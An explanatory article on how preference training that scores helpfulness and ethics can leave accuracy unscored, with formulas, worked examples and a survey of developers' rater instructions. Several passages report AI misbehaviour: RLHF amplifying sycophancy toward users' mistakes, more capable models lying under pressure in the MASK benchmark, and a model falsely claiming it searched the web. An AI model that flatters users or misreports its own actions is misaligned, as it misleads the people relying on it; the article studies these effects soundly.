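# Why preference training on helpfulness and ethics can leave out accuracy, and whether scoring accuracy changes what models learn

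## What are rating criteria, and how do they train a model?

A large language model first learns to predict text. This makes it fluent but not a very good assistant, so developers add preference training, in which people or another model compare answers to the same prompt, and the model being trained learns to write the kind of answer they prefer. The quality on which they compare answers is the rating criterion. It is usually helpfulness, and many developers add harmlessness or ethics, which roughly means that an answer avoids harmful, offensive or immoral content. Accuracy, meaning whether an answer's claims about the world are true, can also be a criterion, but developers often ask raters to consider it only as part of helpfulness, or not at all.

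The choice of criterion can decide which answer wins. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, includes two answers to a person who asks how a US presidential election works. In one, the assistant apologises, says it does not know and suggests Google. The other confidently explains the Electoral College but gets details wrong. It gives the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and 270 is the majority a candidate needs), puts the winning threshold at 250, and leaves senators out of the formula for each state's share. A rater asked which answer is more helpful will probably choose the detailed one, since much of it is right and the other offers nothing, but the apology wins if the rater is asked which answer contains no false statement about elections. A rater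 asked which is less harmful would have little basis for choosing between them.

Anthropic's preference models, which had learned to predict raters' choices, strongly favoured the detailed answer. Bai and colleagues caution that people wrote both answers as a test, whereas the models had trained only on machine-written ones, so the example illustrates the error but doesn't show how often it occurs. The comparison is also lopsided because the other answer is an apology. If that answer were instead short, hedged and correct ("I believe there are 538 electors, with 270 needed to win, but check an official site"), it would be hard to predict which one a rater would choose as more helpful. The choice would depend on how much the rater values length and confidence, and on whether the rater looks up the number.

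### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the three-step sequence that became standard. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the model trained on some 13,000 prompts to give those answers a higher probability. Nobody compares answers in this step, but a rating criterion can already affect the model. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju fine-tuned their models on the answers raters had preferred in a preference dataset, so the raters' preferences shaped those models before any reward existed.

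Next comes the reward model. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula ties that number to the raters' choices:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

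When the scores are equal, the formula predicts that A wins half the time. It predicts 73% when A leads by one point and 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all pairs. Suppose the rater picked the detailed answer about the election, but the reward model scores it one point below the apology. The formula gives that choice a probability of 27%, for a loss of 1.31. Moving the detailed answer to two points above the apology would cut the loss to 0.13, so training pushes the scores in that direction.

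The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, so a reward has no natural zero and no level at which an answer counts as true or acceptable. (Ouyang and colleagues set a zero by hand, at the average score of their contractors' own answers.) The formula also leaves out the rater's reasons, because the training data contain only two texts and a record of which one won. If detailed answers usually win, the score rises with whatever detailed answers have in common, and errors lower it only to the extent that raters noticed them and counted them against the answer. When Bai and colleagues compared score gaps with actual choices, the reward models trained on helpfulness data alone predicted the win rates very well, but whether such models also predict which answers are true depends on the raters.

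The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model in training, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in InstructGPT's case proximal policy optimisation, PPO) shifts the policy towards answers that score well. No person judges these answers. The policy trains to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

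where x is the prompt and y the answer. The KL term, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own answers of log(policy's probability ÷ starting model's probability). It is zero while the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts towards answers that the starting model would rarely give. The constant β sets the price of drifting. Developers charge that price because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text from which it learned.

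One can solve for the policy that strikes this bargain perfectly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution as

policy(y | x) ∝ starting model(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model is twice as likely to give the short correct answer about electors as the detailed false one, and the reward model scores the false one two points higher. With β at 1, the odds shift toward the false answer by a factor of e², about 7.4, so the trained model is 3.7 times as likely to give the false answer as the correct one. With β at 0.5, it is 27 times as likely. The penalty discourages changes in every direction equally, so it protects accuracy only to the extent that the starting model was accurate.

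The same solution yields a shortcut. Turn it round and the reward becomes β · log(policy ÷ starting model), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the policy on the pairs themselves by minimising

−log sigmoid(β · log[policy(winner) ÷ start(winner)] − β · log[policy(loser) ÷ start(loser)])

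Each DPO update raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training. It doesn't change the role of the criteria, because the input is still a list of winners and losers.

### Several criteria, one number

Raters who give a single overall verdict merge their criteria before the data are recorded. Some developers score each criterion separately, but they generally add up the scores before training on them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, examines what is lost when scores are added together in a popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO draws several answers to one prompt, totals each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by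 the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from each answer.

Suppose two answers are scored on two criteria, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer is helpful but false and the other is accurate but useless, both total 1, both have an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. Liu and colleagues point out that when one answer meets neither criterion, the advantages are +0.71 and −0.71 whether the other answer meets one criterion or both. The six possible pairs of totals therefore produce only two distinct signals. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding graded rewards before normalising them also maps many combinations onto one signal.

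If accuracy carries weight in the summed score, accurate answers still score higher on average, and over many prompts the policy moves towards them. But the total doesn't show which criterion earned the points, so a gain in helpfulness can hide a loss in accuracy. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on tool use, mathematics and code, where a program can check correctness, and it is less clear how much this loss of information matters in open conversation.

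### Accuracy, honesty, factual precision and calibration

A developer who decides to score truth has several things to choose from, and they can disagree about the same answer.

A statement is accurate if it matches the world, so "The Electoral College has 538 electors" is accurate whatever produced the sentence. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls this truthfulness and distinguishes it from honesty, which is whether a statement matches what the speaker believes. A model that believes the total is 270 and says so is honest but wrong. If the same model says 538 to please a user who insists on that number, it is being dishonest, even though the number is correct. Honesty also covers what a model reports about itself. The detailed answer in Anthropic's example says it is based on a Google search. If the model had no search tool, that would be a false report of its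 own conduct, even if every figure in the answer were correct.

Claims about what a model believes need to be tested. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model a neutral question three times and count a consistent answer as its belief. They then check whether the model contradicts that answer under a prompt that gives it a reason to lie. (They use "accuracy" to mean whether the belief is true, which differs slightly from whether the model's statement is true.) Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were generally more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Greater knowledge did not bring greater honesty, though Ren and colleagues suggest that the decline in honesty may be due more to how particular developers fine-tuned their models than to size.

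The test would mistake a lie for an honest error if the model told the same lie under the neutral question. For a related reason, Ouyang and colleagues had measured whether a model's statements were true rather than whether the model was honest, since they could not infer what it believed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise treats honesty as having no operational definition where researchers lack insight into what a model assesses as true.

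These differences matter in practice because rewarding one quality need not produce the other. Evans and colleagues warn that if falsehoods are rewarded and only honesty is checked, a system has an incentive to believe the falsehoods, a failure they call strategic delusion. They favour truthfulness as the target, partly because a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest too. That argument doesn't extend to partly truthful systems, since a model that is right 70% of the time could still be lying in many of its wrong answers.

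Factual precision applies the idea of accuracy to long answers, which are rarely all true or all false. *FActScore* (2023) defines it by splitting an answer into small "atomic" claims and taking the share that a chosen source supports. A model can raise its precision by saying less. If the detailed election answer contained seven such claims, four of them correct, it would score 0.57, while a single correct sentence would score 1.0. The apology would not count towards the average, because the measure covers only prompts the model answers.

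Calibration measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 75% confidence and 75 of them are right, it is well calibrated. A poorly informed model that states 20% confidence and is right a fifth of the time is also well calibrated, so calibration is no substitute for accuracy. But good calibration does let a user distinguish trustworthy answers from guesses.

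### Two yardsticks: TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

Much of the evidence on whether preference training harms accuracy comes from question sets, two of which recur. One is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which contains 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Such errors come from imitating human text, and Lin and colleagues found that larger models of the time generally made more of them. Ren and colleagues note that the trend has since reversed, so a high score now partly reflects a bigger and better-informed model.

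TruthfulQA has two forms that measure different things. In the free-answer form, the model writes a sentence and a judge decides whether it asserts anything false. A model that always replied "No comment" would score 100%, so Lin and colleagues also score informativeness. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. A person scored 94% and 87%. In the multiple-choice form, the model evaluates answer options instead of writing its own. The original scoring adds up the probability the model assigns to the true options, whereas Li and colleagues have it pick one of four or five options and report the share of questions it gets right. A drop in "truthfulness" on this form means the model has become worse at picking out the true option, but not necessarily that it would write more false answers. Neither form covers long answers,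 extended conversation or specialist fields.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts rather than popular myths. Each question has a single indisputable answer, and the set includes only questions that OpenAI's own models failed in at least one of four attempts. An automatic grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong name counts as incorrect even if the model hedges, while "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

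The three grades show how often a model abstains, but a single combined score can hide this. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. On the benchmark's combined F-score, GPT-4o came out slightly ahead, 38.4 to 35.0. Wei and colleagues also describe a score that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, Claude comes out ahead, with −7.2 points per hundred questions to GPT-4o's −22.6. Which model counts as more factual therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which someone has to choose.

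Wei and colleagues put the share of faulty questions at about 3%. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) considered the wrong labels, repeated questions and skewed topics serious enough to justify a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Cleaning does not fix the main limitation, which is that people seldom use an assistant only for one-line facts. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions separately and within more complex requests, and found that the answers were systematically inconsistent. For example, a model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it but get it wrong in an account of his life.

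## Which criteria have developers asked raters to judge?

A reward model learns only from which answers raters preferred, so what it can learn about accuracy depends on what developers told raters to look for. The fullest public accounts of those instructions come from five projects from 2022 and 2023. Two are OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of Google conversational models whose replies raters scored on several qualities. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presents Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that can consult a search engine. The fifth project is Meta's Llama 2 (2023). *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI companies have published about this stage of training, quotes the Llama 2 instructions.

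Most of these teams drew on a 2021 proposal by researchers at Anthropic that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers chose these three goals partly because they are "simple and memorable". In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) complain that later teams have been reluctant to define them further. The table shows how each team treated accuracy.

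| Model | What raters judged | Who rated | Where accuracy sat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | A ranking of four to nine answers, plus a quality score and yes/no flags | About 40 screened contractors | Inside the ranking, below helpfulness; a separate flag for made-up information | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Anthropic's assistant | The "more helpful and honest" of two answers in one task, the "more harmful" in another | Mostly US crowdworkers, picked largely for their writing | Inside helpfulness, and at times inside harm | Bai and colleagues |
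| LaMDA | Sensibleness, specificity, interestingness, safety and groundedness, each on its own | Crowdworkers | Mainly in groundedness, meaning support from known sources | Thoppilan and colleagues |
| Sparrow | The best of several replies; whether a conversation broke a given rule | Paid participants | Inside the choice of best reply, with search evidence on screen; also in a few rules | Glaese and colleagues |
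| Llama 2 | Helpfulness and safety, in separate comparisons | Annotators, with little public detail | In the instructions for writing sample answers, with no comparison of its own | Chalkidis |

### Accuracy inside helpfulness

OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they ranked answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the second order reflected what the team really cared about.

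The team did not use this second ordering in training because doing so would have required them to decide when the model should refuse. Different applications carry different risks, so developers would probably want to adjust that threshold for each one, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocuous requests. These are good reasons for caution over harmful requests but weaker ones for accuracy, since a model can often avoid a false statement by hedging or leaving out a detail instead of refusing.

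For its final evaluations, OpenAI defined a truthful output as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A summary should add nothing that is missing from the original text, and a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should point out that she didn't. OpenAI told raters to prefer the more truthful or harmless output unless the other was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. This exception didn't apply to tasks in high-stakes fields such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

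In the US presidential election example, the detailed answer with the wrong numbers should beat the apology under the training instructions. Under the evaluation instructions, the apology should win unless the rater thinks the errors are slight. A rater who doesn't know that there are 538 electors, and doesn't look it up, may well think so, or may not notice any errors. Telling raters to put truth first helps only if they can recognise a false statement, and OpenAI did not directly test for that skill when it selected its contractors. It tested whether they flagged sensitive speech and ranked answers as the researchers did, and how well they answered sensitive prompts. It also asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. Agreement with the researchers' rankings may have reflected some ability to spot errors.

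OpenAI's contractors did label one kind of inaccuracy. They gave each output a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, including whether it contained a "hallucination". This meant information the model had made up in a task where it should have used only the text supplied, such as a summary. But the reward model's loss function uses only the rankings, and Chalkidis finds no mention of any special use of the extra labels in training. A contractor could mark an output as containing a made-up claim and still rank it first, and the reward model would then have learned to score it above the others.

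Anthropic divided the work into two tasks. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked the assistant for help with anything that could be done in text, and at each turn chose the "more helpful and honest" of two replies. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and chose the "more harmful" reply, which training then treated as the worse of the two. The three batches of data Bai and colleagues describe total about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. None of the comparisons has a separate label for honesty.

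Bai and colleagues chose not to focus on honesty or truthfulness. They explain in a footnote that they believed other techniques might train it more efficiently than human feedback alone, and they add elsewhere that many sources of truth do not rest on human judgement. This is reasonable, since a database is a better authority on the number of electors than a crowdworker's impression. But it depends on someone adding those other techniques later, and a developer who reuses the preference data without them leaves honesty unaddressed.

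Anthropic's instructions to workers about accuracy also varied. According to the paper's main text, the team told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking (and workers often preferred replies containing dead web links). But in the longer guide linked from the helpfulness task, Anthropic asked workers to check specific claims and be very careful not to reward anything false. In one example, the guide calls a reply that gives $317 as the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta "a terrible response", because the assistant cannot know the current price. The better reply in the guide admits this, recommends a search engine and offers a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars.

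Partway through the project, Anthropic also sent its regular workers a message with ideas for both tasks. For the harmlessness task, it suggested that they ask for vital information and treat factual inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as harmful. The same false statement could therefore count against a response under "helpful and honest", count against it as a harm, or go unnoticed, depending on the task and which instructions the worker had read. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure doesn't separate disagreements about accuracy from other disagreements.

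Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that workers who interpret the criteria as they see fit will apply them inconsistently. Anthropic argued that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" might be as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. That may be right for questions of taste, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. The argument is less convincing for facts, because if most workers share a misconception, or none of them looks up a number, collecting more of their votes only increases the reward model's confidence in the error.

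Meta also separated its comparisons for Llama 2, collecting judgements of helpfulness and safety in different tasks. It trained a reward model for each and later merged the two scores. Chalkidis quotes Meta as explaining that separate tasks allowed more specific guidelines for each. Meta defined helpfulness as how well a response fulfils the user's request and provides the requested information, and safety as whether the response is unsafe. A rater could reasonably take "requested information" to mean correct information, but the definition does not specify this.

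Meta did ask the people who wrote sample answers for Llama 2 to make them "informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless". The model could therefore learn from truthful examples during supervised fine-tuning, but in the preference stage, which used about 1.4 million comparisons, raters had no separate task for judging accuracy. Meta also trained Llama 2's reward models on public preference data, including Anthropic's, so some of the judgments came from workers who had followed Anthropic's instructions.

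### Accuracy with a score or evidence of its own

Google had reason to score LaMDA's replies on separate qualities, because larger models produced better conversation but size alone improved safety and agreement with known sources much less. An overall quality score would have risen with size and hidden this difference. Thoppilan and colleagues also found separate scores easier to act on, because they could look through replies that scored badly on one quality and work out a remedy.

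"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" defines groundedness as the share of replies that authoritative sources can support, counting only replies that make claims about the outside world. Replies without such claims, such as "That's a great idea", are left out. Informativeness is the number of supported replies as a share of all replies. If a model gives 100 replies, 40 of which make claims, and sources support 30 of those, its groundedness is 75% and its informativeness is 30%. If only ten replies made claims and all were supported, groundedness would rise to 100% but informativeness would fall to 10%. Reporting both measures makes it easier to see when a model has high groundedness only because it makes few claims.

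Groundedness differs from accuracy, as Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge, because a source can be wrong. It does let users check a claim against its source. Google also asked raters to treat factually wrong replies as not sensible and misinformation as unsafe, so accuracy had some influence on the sensibleness and safety scores.

Google used these judgements differently from OpenAI and Anthropic. It used ratings of quality and safety to train LaMDA to filter and rank its own candidate replies. For groundedness, crowdworkers researched claims with tools such as a search engine, and Google trained the model to imitate them. LaMDA learned a procedure for checking claims without reinforcement learning against a groundedness reward. LaMDA's training shows that a developer can measure accuracy separately and train for it, but not what happens when accuracy becomes one of the rewards in RLHF.

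When Google tested LaMDA in particular roles, such as teaching, it used a stricter definition of helpfulness than the other teams. A reply counted as helpful only if the user had confirmed through independent research that its information was correct, and also found it helpful. The detailed election answer would fail under that definition, however much a reader liked it. Google used the definition for testing, but it shows that a developer can require an answer to be accurate before it counts as helpful, so that a large amount of useful material can't make up for a few errors.

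DeepMind wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless. Glaese and colleagues took these goals from Anthropic but replaced "honest" with "correct" because they said their methods did not address honesty directly. In one task, participants read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several ways to continue it. In another, they saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether it had. The 23 rules included bans on threats and on claiming to have feelings. DeepMind trained separate reward models on the preferences and on the rule judgements, and used both in reinforcement learning.

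The developers used rules because broad labels such as "toxic" mean different things to different people. A short rule that raters can understand without other context produces more targeted judgements and directs people towards the failures that developers want to find. Some rules concerned correctness, but they covered false statements that raters might otherwise let pass, such as a model's claim to have a body or to have acted in the physical world. One rule prohibited financial advice. For ordinary facts, such as the number of electors, accuracy still depended mainly on which reply the participant liked best.

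DeepMind addressed ordinary accuracy mainly by showing participants Sparrow's evidence. When Sparrow searched the web, the interface displayed the passage it had found next to its reply, so participants could check the claim without doing separate research. Glaese and colleagues reason that human supervision works only if the humans are well informed. Participants also gave feedback on the evidence, and in tests on factual questions they judged Sparrow's answers plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

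Showing participants a source passage beside each reply helps them notice errors in a way that rewording the question cannot. If the passage says there are 538 electors and the reply says 270, the error is hard to miss, even when participants are asked only which reply is best. But the search has to find a good passage, and participants have to read it properly. DeepMind found that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to decide whether a statement followed faithfully from its evidence.

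### From stated principle to scored criterion

Chalkidis concluded that developers universally define alignment by helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. He asked the same ten questions about each of six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He looked for answers in the developers' papers, technical reports and system cards, from InstructGPT to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

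A company can publish the principle that its model should be truthful without ever asking a rater to compare two answers for truth. The principle becomes a scored criterion when a person, a model or a program judges answers by it and the developer uses the result in training. The surveyed documents state many principles but give only a few clear signs that developers scored answers by them.

Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 gives the most complete list of criteria, with labelling guidelines that cover truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and debiasing. Raters who follow these guidelines have an explicit instruction to consider truthfulness, although Chalkidis does not report whether they scored it separately or as part of one overall verdict. For Qwen 3, released in 2025, Alibaba describes preference alignment as improving "helpfulness, engagement, and style". Truthfulness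 is not among the stated aims of this stage, though it may have been part of Qwen 3's training at another.

OpenAI took a narrower step with GPT-4, generating artificial comparisons about hallucinations and adding them to the reward model's training data. These covered tasks where the model should use only the text supplied, so accuracy, or at least faithfulness to that text, could decide which answer won. OpenAI says that after pre-training it trained GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy, meaning flattery of the user or agreement at the expense of accuracy, and it also mentions reducing hallucinations. Less sycophancy should help accuracy when a user is wrong, but a model that doesn't flatter users can still invent facts, such as dates.

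It can be hard to tell a principle from a criterion, as Google's documents show. The first Gemini report says that Google designed this stage of training to balance creativity, factuality, safety and other objectives, and that the model should prefer neutral answers based on authoritative facts where a consensus exists. Human raters compared answers and gave feedback on individual ones. But from what Chalkidis could find, nobody outside Google can tell whether factuality was a question that raters answered, a separate reward or a test that Google ran afterwards.

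Accuracy can also affect training without deciding any comparison between answers. For Gemma 2, Google chose the final data mixture and training recipe by how well they improved helpfulness while limiting harms related to safety and hallucinations. Google could therefore keep a recipe that produced a model with fewer hallucinations, even if no rater had compared two answers for accuracy. This selection can favor accuracy, but much less often than a reward can, because developers are choosing between whole models, whereas a reward applies to every answer.

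Meta's stated aim for Llama 3 is closer to honesty. Meta wrote that post-training should make the model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. A model that achieved this would abstain only when it lacked the information, so it would make fewer false statements.

The exact question matters even when a company has written down its principles, as Anthropic has. Since Claude 2, Anthropic has described a "constitution", a published list of principles that guides a model when it compares answers in place of a human rater. Anthropic says this makes explicit the values that human feedback would leave implicit. But the model still makes each comparison in response to a specific prompt. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote one from Anthropic's original 2022 work on the method. In it, the model has to say which response is less harmful and choose what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly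 person" would more likely say.

The prompt doesn't ask whether either answer is true. It may favour honesty indirectly, since a wise and ethical person would presumably not lie, but a polite, friendly answer can still contain the wrong number of electors. A principle of honesty elsewhere in the constitution would affect this comparison only if the judge also had to apply it here. Anthropic also still uses human raters. Its documents for Claude 3 say that data workers select preferred outputs and evaluate them by "a broad range of criteria", but Chalkidis does not find those criteria listed.

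### Priorities when criteria conflict

A list of criteria that includes both truthfulness and helpfulness leaves open which should take priority when they conflict. Chalkidis therefore looked for statements of priorities in developers' instructions to raters and in how they later weighted their data, but found few. OpenAI gave the two orderings for InstructGPT but, according to the survey, stated no priorities for GPT-4 or its successors. For its 2022 paper, Anthropic gave raters no rule for choosing between helpfulness and harmlessness, and handled the tension by changing the proportions of the two kinds of data. For Llama 2, Meta told people who wrote sample answers to put harmlessness above helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic response. For Llama 3, it experimented with the ratio of adversarial, borderline and helpful examples to balance unnecessary refusals against breaches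 of its safety policies. The Gemini report mentions "a particular focus on safety" without explaining how Google enforced it, and the survey found no statement of priorities for Gemma or Qwen.

Almost all of these statements are about weighing helpfulness against harm. Among the documents surveyed, only InstructGPT's include instructions for when the more helpful answer is less true. A rule about harm is not a substitute, because many false statements are harmless in the ordinary sense. For example, Meta's safety guidelines give raters no reason to mark down an answer that wrongly says a US presidential candidate needs 250 electoral votes to win.

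Companies may have detailed rules that they keep secret, so what their public documents omit is weak evidence about their private practice. Chalkidis relied on what companies chose to publish, and his survey, a working paper last updated in September 2025, leaves out several developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral. He also suggests other explanations for the missing detail: newer reports concentrate on reasoning and tool use, there may be little new to say about human feedback, and models now make many of the judgements that people used to make. Developers have published detailed accounts of how they collected and used preferences only for early versions of the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

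As a result, if a new commercial model makes more false statements than the last one, outsiders usually cannot tell whether its raters ignored accuracy, ranked it below helpfulness or missed the errors. A direct test needs preference data that researchers can inspect and train on. Of the companies surveyed, only Anthropic has released data from one of these model families, and those comparisons date from 2022. Other public collections exist, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer, but Chalkidis cautions that it is unclear how closely they resemble the surveyed companies' data.

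## Why can a quality that nobody scores get worse?

When raters don't score accuracy, training can still raise or lower it, depending on whether the answers that score well are also the true ones. A model trained only for helpfulness should make fewer mistakes if raters find correct answers more helpful, but it will make more if they prefer long, confident answers and such answers contain more errors.

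### The condition for accuracy to rise or fall

In the formula for the ideal policy, which weights each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), 1/β measures how hard training pushes towards reward. At zero the policy is still the starting model, and as 1/β grows the highest-scoring answers crowd out the rest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove how the average of any bounded property of the answers changes along the way. For accuracy, the result is

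rate of change of average accuracy as 1/β grows = covariance(accuracy, reward)

where the average and the covariance both run over the answers that the policy currently gives to a prompt. The covariance is the average of (accuracy − average accuracy) × (reward − average reward). It is positive when answers with above-average rewards tend to be more accurate than average, and negative when they tend to be less accurate.

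Raising 1/β by a small amount d multiplies each answer's probability by about 1 + d × (reward − average reward), so probability shifts from answers with below-average reward to answers with above-average reward. Summing each answer's accuracy times its change in probability shows that average accuracy changes by about d times the covariance between accuracy and reward. Unscored accuracy therefore rises when this covariance is positive and falls when it is negative. It can fall even if raters don't dislike the truth, because they may like something that false answers have more of.

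### A worked example

Suppose a model can explain US presidential elections in two ways. Answer A is detailed and confident but gets several numbers wrong, and it scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.9 for ethics and 0.4 for accuracy. Answer B is shorter and almost entirely correct, and it scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. If the developer gives helpfulness and ethics a weight of 0.5 each and leaves accuracy out, A gets a reward of 0.90 and B gets 0.80. The answers tie on ethics, so the difference comes entirely from helpfulness. With β at 0.1, this difference multiplies A's odds by e, about 2.7. A model that began by giving each answer half the time ends up giving A 73% of the time, and its average accuracy falls from about 0.68 to 0.55.

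If the developer adds accuracy to the sum at a weight of 0.3 and keeps the other weights, B gains 0.165 on A, which turns its deficit of 0.10 into a lead of 0.065. The model then gives A about 34% of the time, and average accuracy rises to 0.76. B overtakes A once the weight passes about 0.18, which is 0.10 divided by the accuracy gap of 0.55. At that weight, the answers tie and the model stays where it began. A smaller weight slows the loss of accuracy but doesn't stop it.

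These figures assume that the accuracy score captures the whole gap. If raters notice only a quarter of it, they see a difference of about 0.14, and the developer needs a weight of 0.73 to reach a tie, which is more than the weight on helpfulness. A developer who gave accuracy a weight of 0.3 and saw the model get worse anyway might decide that scoring accuracy doesn't work, when the problem was that raters had missed most of the errors.

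The result depends on the starting model as well as the weights. If the model gives answer B 99 times out of 100, the original reward, which leaves out accuracy, raises A's share only to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when a model is already confident in the correct answer. Most of the damage should therefore occur on questions where the model sometimes gives a true answer and sometimes a false one, with little on facts it almost always gets right.

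### How the direction can change during training

With only two answers, the covariance keeps the same sign throughout, but adding a third can reverse it. Suppose a third answer, C, is garbled and rather rude. It scores 0.1 for helpfulness, 0.5 for ethics and 0.2 for accuracy. Accuracy again has no weight, so C earns 0.30. The model starts by giving each answer a third of the time.

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average accuracy |
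|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 39% | 14% | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 57% | 38% | 5% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | under 1% | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% | under 1% | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly removes C, which is both unhelpful and inaccurate, so accuracy improves although nobody scores it. Once C has almost gone, training mainly replaces B with A, and accuracy drops, eventually below its starting level. Training on helpfulness and ethics therefore makes the model more accurate than it was at the start when β is 0.25, but less accurate when β is 0.05.

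The reversal can also go the other way. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few correct answers earn very high rewards while most earn little. Light training then makes false answers more common, but stronger training makes the few highly rewarded correct answers dominate.

Counting raters' votes is not enough to tell whether training will make a model more or less accurate. Suppose that 85% of a model's false answers contain subtle errors and are preferred to a true answer 60% of the time, while the other 15% contain obvious errors and are preferred only 5% of the time. Raters then choose the false answer in about 52% of comparisons. Yet the Bradley-Terry formula gives the false answers a slightly lower average score than the true ones, because the few with obvious errors score far below a true answer, while the many with subtle errors score only a little above it. Light training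 would therefore make this model a little more accurate, even though raters choose the false answer more often.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on models for legal reasoning, proposes that developers track the correlation between the training reward and the true reward over a moving window of recent answers. The correlation stays near 1 while the training reward is a good guide to the true reward, and drifts towards zero or below when it stops being one. Tracking it requires someone to measure the true reward, which for accuracy means checking at least a sample of answers during training, even if the results are never used in the reward.

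Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score. The team then sampled N answers to each prompt from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling). As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers grew on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher and shrank on the others.

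The result supports the theory because the researchers had measured the gaps on answers from a different model. However, the reward models may have favored an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself, because the two sets of answers were produced with different instructions, one of which asked the model to support the user. False answers become more common either way, but the difference would matter to a developer who wanted to fix the reward.

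### Paying for what one can measure

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking, and writing.

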